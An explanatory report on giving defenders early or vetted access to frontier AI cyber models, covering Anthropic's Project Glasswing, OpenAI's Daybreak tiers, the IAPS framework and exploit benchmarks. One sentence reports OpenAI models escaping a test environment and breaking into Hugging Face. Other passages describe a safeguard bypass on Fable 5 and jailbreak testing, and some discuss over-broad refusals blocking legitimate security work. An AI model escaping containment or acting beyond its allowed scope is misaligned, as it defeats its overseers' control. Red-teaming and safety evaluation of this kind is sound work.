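# Giving defenders and public institutions early access to frontier AI

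## What early access is and where the idea comes from

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has used an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the general public, to look for security flaws in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws found by this snapshot and other Claude models to the maintainers of 680 projects, and it knew of 629 that the maintainers had fixed.

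This is an example of early access, the use of an AI model, or a less restricted version of one, before the general public has it. The models are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones at a given time. Early access is meant to help defenders, which includes anyone who protects systems or people from attack, such as a volunteer who maintains a software library, a hospital's security team or a public health agency.

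Companies don't give everyone the model at once because its skills are dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A defender may want an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, but a criminal can put the same exploit into malware. AI companies therefore use safeguards, meaning trained refusals, automatic filters and monitoring, to limit what a model will do for a user. Safeguards also get in the way of honest security work, so some companies offer vetted access, which they grant after checking a user's identity and purpose.

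Differential access is the wider strategy of shaping who can use a dangerous AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers get a comparable capability. OpenAI calls this period the defender's window. It ends, at the latest, when someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, since anyone can run such a model and remove its safeguards.

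### From discovery to installation

What defenders can do with a head start depends on how software gets repaired, which takes several steps after a flaw is found. A model first flags every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* calls a candidate. Outside security firms then weed out the false alarms. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company sends it privately to the vendor or volunteer who maintains the software. If Anthropic has a draft patch, which is a proposed change to the software that removes the vulnerability, the report includes it.

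Private reporting lets the maintainer work on a patch before the details are public. It also lets a slow vendor leave the flaw unpatched for years, so researchers set a deadline, customarily 90 days, and publish the details when it runs out. In 2021, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, adopted a *90+30 policy*. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. A patch on day 47, for example, meant publication on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details then, unless a fix was so close that it granted a short grace period. When attackers were already using the flaw, the deadline was seven days instead of 90.

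The extra 30 days existed because a patch protects only people who have installed it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, called the delay between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap", and pointed to an earlier delay that people tend to miss. When the maker of a chip driver fixes its code, for example, phone owners cannot install the fix until the phone companies that ship the driver include it in their own updates.

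AI has put this timetable under strain. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reported that Project Zero was finding several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year, and that attackers could now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. In November 2026 the team dropped the separate 30 days. It now publishes on day 90 regardless of when the vendor releases a patch, and will publish on day 60 from February 2027 and day 30 from January 2028. Under the current rule, a vendor that patches on day 83 gives users a week to install the patch before the details are published. Under the 2028 rule, if a vendor patches on day 47, the details will have been public for 17 days. Silvanovich phased in the cut partly because vendors warned that an immediate one would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers and that some vendors would stop trying to meet the deadline.

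Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) made a similar cut for reports from January 2027 onward, to 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic says that 90 days made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, but that a flaw one model can find is now increasingly likely to be found by another. It still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, whereas Silvanovich thinks such a wait creates a false sense of secrecy. She is probably right about well-equipped attackers, who can use a model to work out the flaw from the patch, but less capable attackers may still need the published details.

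Maintainers have less time and more reports. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser. Hathaway argues that AI is exposing flaws that the industry left in its products over decades of putting speed ahead of security. She calls for sustained investment in automated repair as well as faster patching.

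### Where the idea comes from

The idea behind early access predates frontier AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to humanity's survival, and called it differential technological development. He argued that even if somebody will eventually build every feasible technology, people can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, also addresses the objection that trying to steer progress is futile. Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He also urged more work on disease monitoring and stockpiles of antidotes, which would help against both natural and engineered pandemics.

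This advice is hard to apply to a frontier model. A government can fund a vaccine while restricting the pathogen because the two are separate. But a model that finds software flaws can serve both defense and attack, so nobody can speed up development of the protective capability alone. A developer can still choose who gets to use the model first. Early access therefore applies differential technological development to the order in which people get a technology, rather than the order in which technologies are developed.

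Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made the idea more political. His essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, argued for quickly building technologies that favor defense. He calls this d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, and the "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His examples include air filtering, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions, and software tools that are more useful for protecting than for destroying. He warns that central power is often the source of the danger, and that where attack is easy, someone will pose as everyone's protector and stay in power permanently.

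People often cite d/acc in support of giving defenders AI first, but it supports the goal of strengthening defense more than the method of selective access. Someone has to choose who gets access, and so far that has mostly been an AI company or a government, the kind of central authority Buterin distrusts. He accepts that there may be too little time to rely on defensive technology alone. One of his proposals is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every operator a reason to secure its own systems, without anyone having to choose who counts as a defender.

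### The IAPS framework

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, turned the idea into a procedure in a June 2025 guide for AI developers that covers only cybersecurity. The guide, *Asymmetry by Design*, criticizes developers for deciding whether to release a risky capability based on how people might misuse it, without systematically asking which defenders could use it.

IAPS offers three approaches, ordered by how dangerous a model's cyber abilities are. Promote Access is for the least dangerous models. The developer releases the model widely, perhaps publishing its weights, and encourages defenders to use it by offering discounts, training and early trials. There is little oversight, so some users will misuse the model. Under Manage Access, which is for riskier models, the developer checks who its users are and sorts them into tiers. In IAPS's example, the top tier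 is operating-system makers and security vendors, who get the model with minimal safeguards. Below them, smaller vendors and independent researchers can have the model write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be exploited, but can't have it plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets the model with full safeguards. Manage Access takes administrative effort, and some of the filtering it relies on still needed research when IAPS proposed it.

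Deny by Default is for a model that could give a small criminal group the powers of a state. Only a select few may use the model, under continuous monitoring, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments may. IAPS still wants some defenders to benefit, because it fears an "offensive overhang", in which most organizations have nothing comparable when a hostile state builds or steals such a model. Deny by Default is also hard on water utilities, schools and hospitals, which attackers already target and which often cannot afford even basic protection.

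IAPS grades defenders on two scales to decide who gets early access. Maturity is how secure an organization already is and how well it could adopt AI tools. Criticality is how much else depends on it. Microsoft, Apple and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rank high on both, and IAPS calls them Keystone Defenders. Many power companies are Low-Maturity Critical Actors, because a lot depends on them but they have little capacity to use AI. Independent researchers and bug hunters, whom IAPS calls Force Multipliers, are skilled, but little else depends on them. They get access after the other two groups. IAPS expects them to be among the first to lose dual-use access if a model's abilities jump, since they are numerous and hard to oversee.

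IAPS puts low-maturity organizations near the front of the line, but it also recommends giving advanced access only to organizations that meet a security baseline, which many low-maturity ones would fail. Those organizations can still benefit indirectly. For example, a power company's security vendor can get access to the model and use it to improve the product it provides to the power company.

The process has six steps: assess the model's cyber capabilities, set goals, select defenders, choose an approach, plan the policies that go with it, and put technical controls in place. IAPS illustrates the process with a model that can find complex flaws in code, using invented scores to show how the steps connect.

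IAPS borrows a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0, no skill, through 3 for a practitioner and 4 for an expert, up to 6 for a well-resourced state. Suppose the model scores 2 at hiding its tracks and 4 at finding and exploiting flaws. The highest score counts, so the developer treats it as a level 4 model. Its goal is to reduce vulnerabilities in widely used open-source libraries, which points toward people who write and examine code and away from, say, a power company's incident-response team. After checking maturity and criticality, the developer might arrive at this list:

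- operating-system makers that ship the libraries, with minimal safeguards
- library maintainers and vetted researchers, with permission to produce proof-of-concept exploits
- utilities, through the vendors that already handle their security
- the public, with exploit requests blocked

Under the Manage Access approach, the policy step could be for the developer to give major software makers 90 days to search their own systems for vulnerabilities before a wider release. IAPS suggests this period, modeled on vulnerability disclosure. The technical controls would include hardware security keys at login and logs of what each user asks for.

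If the model had scored 5, equivalent to a moderately resourced state, the list would probably shrink to the operating-system makers, and the researchers would get only the findings the developer chose to share. IAPS sets no cut-off that ties a level to an approach, so two careful developers could follow the same six steps with the same model and end up with different lists. IAPS presents this flexibility as a virtue, but it also means that nobody can use the framework to settle a dispute about who belongs on the list.

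IAPS closes with four example schemes:

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerator for critical-infrastructure cybersecurity innovators | Promote Access | Many startups and established vendors | Build products that detect threats or faulty settings, for instance in energy systems |
| B. Dual-use authorization for security researchers | Manage Access | Many vetted researchers and academics | Find flaws and write proof-of-concept exploits, under monitoring |
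| C. Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small group of Keystone Defenders | Catch flaws before software ships, patch faster and detect intrusions |
| D. High-capability adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | Very few operators; other defenders receive results | Simulate attacks by a state and notify the owners of vulnerable systems |

Parts of this existed by late 2026. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts Claude's safeguards for legitimate defensive work, much as scheme B proposes. Anthropic's OSS Scanner partly resembles scheme D, in that the company runs its strongest models on the code of important open-source projects and sends the findings to the maintainers, who benefit without operating the models themselves. In a follow-up memo for IAPS, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*,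 Christopher Covino and Shaun Ee ask governments to develop standard tests of cyber capability, fund defensive tools, and pay for training and technical help for local governments and critical infrastructure.

### The link to alignment

Early access also bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. A model is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or overseer wants. Even if developers achieved this completely, a model without safeguards would help a ransomware gang that used it, and it would not help a hospital that lacked access. An intent-aligned model protects society only if the people who protect society get it in time and in a form they can use. A water utility with no staff who can run the model would not benefit from it, even with free access before anyone else.

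A defender who lets a model work on live systems also depends on the model to stick to its task, which vetting the user cannot ensure. Buterin would add that a defense is poor if it works only while the AI behaves well.

People who want AI to strengthen defense disagree about who should get it first. Some would start with a small vetted circle, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, its controlled-access program for Mythos. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners may now pass on what they learn. Others would give access to anyone whose identity is verified. A third group would let government agencies see models first, and a US order of June 2026 uses the term "covered frontier model" for one whose cyber capabilities qualify it for that treatment. Others mainly want to equip public institutions that would otherwise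 fall behind, while some critics reject selective access altogether. These groups also disagree about how long the head start lasts, which depends partly on whether AI favors attack or defense, and about whether finding more flaws leads to more installed repairs. Other disputes concern whether the models will stay within bounds, whether a method built for software would work for biology, and who gains power from early access. One risk is capture, in which the companies or officials who run a public program use it to serve themselves.

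## The case for starting with a small vetted circle

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, about 50 organizations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

The argument for starting with a small vetted circle starts from the expectation that other developers would build models with the same skills as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warns that such models would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to deploying them safely. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later predicted that they would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. If so, keeping Mythos Preview from the public could only delay the danger, and the delay would help only if defenders used the time.

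Anthropic also had no safe way to give the model to everyone. Its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) concedes that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. A general release would have given the model to criminals and hospitals on the same day. Criminals would probably have attacked before hospitals could protect themselves, since an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to wait for a patch, test it and install it.

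The circle could be small because many organizations run the same software. A bank, a hospital and a phone maker may all depend on one open-source library. If its maintainers fix a flaw, the update protects everyone who installs it, including people without access to the model. Anthropic believes that fixes to its first partners' code reduce the risk for billions of people.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, compare language models to fuzzers, which feed a program random inputs until it crashes. When security researchers first deployed fuzzers, some people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a routine part of protecting open-source code. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually favor defenders too. In the short term, they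 think attackers could benefit more if developers release models carelessly, so they see restricted access as a way through the transition.

The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring, because when a fuzzer finds a crash, a skilled person still has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could do both. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Cheng and colleagues cite this ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

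### What the model could do

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Maintainers had patched all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

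Mythos Preview's largest improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was in building exploits. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times, though the test version of Firefox lacked some of the browser's normal defenses.

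The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. AISI also ran The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

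AISI then received a newer version of the model, the one that Anthropic's partners had. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI's first results had therefore understated the capability of the model the partners were using. Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-run company because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

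Two academic benchmarks tested exploit-building on real flaws that developers had already fixed. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) used 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. They gave each model the patch, left the engine's standard defenses on, and measured how far it progressed through 16 ranked capabilities, the highest of which was running arbitrary code inside V8. Mythos Preview reached that level on 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight public models could usually trigger a crash but got little further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the only public model to reach the highest level, on a single flaw and only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Because every model started from a published patch, the benchmark gives a fair picture of what an attacker could do to people who are slow to install updates.

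*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested models on a much larger set of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. For each flaw, a model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to build an exploit. In the main test, with standard defenses off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120, though GPT-5.5 exploited more of the Linux kernel flaws (22, compared with 12). Turning the defenses on cut the success rates substantially but not to zero.

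| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in 10 attempts | 6 (earlier version: 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Cooling Tower, complete attacks in 10 attempts | 3 (earlier version: 0) | 0 | 0 |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model reached the top of the ladder, out of 41 | 18 | 0 (1 in OpenAI's own tool) | 0 |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited, out of 898 | 157 | 120 | 15 |

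AISI's results are the most independent of these. Anthropic ran the ExploitBench trials of its own models and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Wang's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although the academics designed the benchmark.

### How Project Glasswing worked

The launch post lists eleven outside partners. Nine are technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the eleven partners fit the IAPS guide's description of Keystone Defenders.

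Partners could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to stage attacks on their own systems. In return, they agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Some partners also used the model for other kinds of defense. At one bank, it helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

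Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two programs, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Volunteer maintainers could apply for access through a separate program.

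On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose them based on whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had covered poorly, and each member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

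A test based on how many people an attack would affect favors large organizations. This is one of the complaints against selective access, but that preference follows from the argument about shared software. A company whose code runs in hundreds of water utilities can protect all of them at once, while a town's utility can protect only itself.

Each new member also gives thieves another possible way into the model. Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that a controlled rollout was the right instinct but that organizations with access become high-value targets. He wants continuous checks on them, with results that outsiders can verify. Anthropic's entry requirements address part of this problem, but a partner that was secure when it joined may not stay secure.

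Anthropic never argued that the circle should stay small. In its June announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while Project Glasswing had reached about 200.

### A public model and a restricted one

In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic also repeated that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, it released a model of this class to everyone. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that this came less than three months after the company judged no existing safeguards sufficient.

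Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flag one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. They also detect attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and set them cautiously, so they also flag some harmless requests. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

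Anthropic's evidence that the safeguards were now good enough came mostly from people trying to break them. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside researchers competing for a reward found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior. AISI made some progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

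The June release did not quite reverse the April post, which ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview itself but gave safe release of similar models as the eventual goal. In making the June release, Anthropic did concede that it no longer needed to withhold the whole model to withhold its hacking skills. Most people who wanted it for writing software or analyzing documents posed no threat, and had gone without it for two months because the company couldn't yet separate those uses from the dangerous ones. Because anyone can now use the underlying model, the new arrangement also adds a risk that the defenders' head start could end overnight if the classifiers fail badly.

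The vetted circle remained after the public release of Fable 5 because the model's safeguards block a good deal of legitimate security work. They are meant to stop ambiguous requests, such as a search for vulnerabilities, as well as plainly malicious ones. A hospital's security team that asked Fable 5 to look for flaws would therefore probably get its answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The public release gave small defenders a better general-purpose model, but not the cyber capabilities available to the Glasswing partners.

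The first serious dispute about the safeguards came within three days. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the partners defending critical software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker public models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, which suggests that the bypass had not exposed the model's most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

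The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then some US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the remaining American and foreign partners. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger program with three tiers of access.

### Was it marketing?

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is an effective way to draw attention to it. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an analyst's commentary, is sympathetic to cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as scaremongering to promote its models, and notes how soon Fable followed Mythos Preview. The restricted launch also had commercial advantages. The $100 million was in credits for Anthropic's own product, and gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to it.

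Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*, recounts how Fortune revealed the model in March, before its launch, after Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public. Shares in seven security companies fell by between 5% and 11%. The draft described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic had written the draft for publication, so the leak doesn't prove that the company believed this privately.

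The abilities are better evidence than the company's motives. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). According to the paper, some people saw no difference between the two models because some tests had used the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

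Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 major organizations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE says even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited library that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

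The curl result comes from a single well-examined library, which makes it a hard test and weak evidence about code that has been checked less thoroughly. Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at judging which flaws are serious. This helps defenders a great deal when human checking slows them down.

The marketing charge therefore fails for exploit-building, where the model was unusual and a general release would have helped attackers most. It is stronger against the idea that defenders needed Mythos Preview to start finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues advised organizations outside the circle not to wait, since a company that had never searched its code with AI could probably find hundreds of vulnerabilities with the models already on sale.

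## The case for wide access with checked identity

A security team using the public models soon runs into their safeguards. OpenAI gives an example involving React, a toolkit for building websites, whose developers disclosed a critical vulnerability in December 2025. A team that has fixed the flaw on its own site may want to test the fix by attacking the site. If it asks GPT-5.5 to write the exploit, OpenAI's filters may flag the chat, or the model may refuse and offer something safer. The warning directs the user to Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that loosens the restrictions for security workers once OpenAI has checked who they are.

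OpenAI says it aims to admit defenders of every size, as long as it can verify them, instead of starting with a few dozen organizations it considers important.

### Why a small circle is not enough

Fixing shared software protects everyone who installs the fix, which is the best argument for limiting access to a small circle. But organizations also make mistakes when they set up their own systems. Greg Brockman's *The Defender's Window* gives a modest example. Brockman, the president of OpenAI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems. His settings let attackers forge email from him, one of his hosting services passed requests to another without encryption, and the site used an insecure version of a common library. The model then spent an hour fixing the problems. Even if Project Glasswing's partners had repaired every flaw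 in their own products, his settings would still have needed fixing.

The example supports wide use of AI better than it supports wide access to restricted models, since Brockman needed no special permission. Nine of the ten steps he recommends to other organizations don't require it either. For the other step, investigating a break-in, he advises security teams to get vetted access before they need it and to practice analyzing logs and alerts with the model.

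Speed is another reason to check identities instead of choosing members one at a time. Brockman wrote in August that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Project Glasswing took two months to grow from about 50 organizations to 200. OpenAI's program, which verifies individuals automatically, grew from a pilot in February to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April, according to *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, an automated summary of an OpenAI announcement.

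OpenAI also thinks it would be neither workable nor right for anyone to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," according to the reference page *AI Security*. Handpicking who gets access can distort competition as well as leave people unprotected. CrowdStrike was in Project Glasswing from the start, so a rival security startup outside it had to compete using a weaker model. OpenAI's alternative is a "know your customer" check, like the one a bank makes before it opens an account. Another summary of the April announcement, *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, describes these checks as an objective way to avoid arbitrary gatekeeping.

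*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists 17 organizations as first participants. Eight were banks or investment firms, and five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also among Glasswing's eleven launch partners. Smaller defenders could still apply to OpenAI's program, whereas outsiders could not apply to Anthropic's on the basis of interest alone.

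Refusals can also hinder defenders. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI points out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from someone who wants to patch them or someone who wants to exploit them. A filter that sees only the words cannot tell which. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), written for the data company Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli say that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and they count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They also tested models with 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of them, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. An attacker refused by one model can therefore often turn to another, though it will be a worse one.

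Most users are honest, but one criminal can attack thousands of organizations. Because honest users are the majority, checking who users are is more attractive than a stricter filter. If the company knows that an account belongs to a hospital's security team, it can judge a request by more than its wording.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it also argued for broad access on the grounds that its tests had shown the model to be better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. This gave defenders an opportunity that might narrow as attack skills improved. The argument soon weakened. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. That was more than five times as many as in a July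 study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's two policy plans reflect the change. The April one, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), has five parts:

- democratizing cyber defense
- coordinating across government and industry
- strengthening security around frontier cyber capabilities
- preserving visibility and control in deployment
- enabling users to protect themselves

So wide access was always meant to be supervised. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI introduced its October plan and called the defender's window a limited opportunity. It also added a danger missing from the April summary, AI systems that act beyond their intended boundaries. Over the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

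### How OpenAI's program grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Security workers who passed the program's checks faced fewer restrictions on work that OpenAI considered high-risk. Those who needed a more permissive model could express interest in a separate invitation-only program. Stealing data, making malware and testing systems without authorization were still prohibited for everyone. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

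In April, OpenAI opened the program to far more people and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model trained to refuse less. Members with this model could examine compiled software, the form in which most programs and most malware reach a computer, without the source code. OpenAI gave the model first to vetted security vendors and researchers rather than to all members. It also gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for testing.

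OpenAI launched Daybreak, a broader cybersecurity service, in May. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with looser safeguards for work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for penetration testers and red teamers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. In June, OpenAI began letting security vendors build the middle level into products for their customers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

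The two restricted levels became Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue gives members GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen requests, but the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at specialized work such as building exploits.

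OpenAI measured the effect with requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or gaining more control over a machine than a user should have.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue membership gave almost no benefit for this kind of work. OpenAI intends Blue for other work, including code review and incident response, which the test did not cover. The test also counted whether a model responded, not whether its response was correct.

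One request was for a Mac tool that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Of the four setups OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester could use the tool to show a company what an intruder might take from an employee's laptop, but a thief could use it to get into the employee's accounts. No filter could tell them apart from the request alone, so preventing misuse in this case depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI gives access to.

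In August, Red expanded what users were permitted to do more than it improved the model's skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on the standard version of ExploitBench and at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, possibly because the Cyber model wrote shorter reports. GPT-6 Cyber is a larger improvement in skill. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

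In November, only a few approved Red customers had GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest cyber model. OpenAI had trained it to stay within the scope that its users set, and said the rest of Red would get it over the following weeks. Meanwhile, OpenAI let more organizations and individual researchers test Astra, its general model, for defensive work through Blue.

### How the companies check and watch their users

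Identity is relatively easy to check. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* rules, an individual must show a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. These checks establish who is applying but reveal little about what the applicant will do, so both companies also ask applicants to describe or attest to their work.

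An approved organization then needs a way to control which of its staff have the special access. Anthropic's customers can limit it to particular staff roles or to a separate workspace, so that the security team has it but the marketing department does not. In the tier for penetration testers, an organization can approve up to 75 people. If a customer on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

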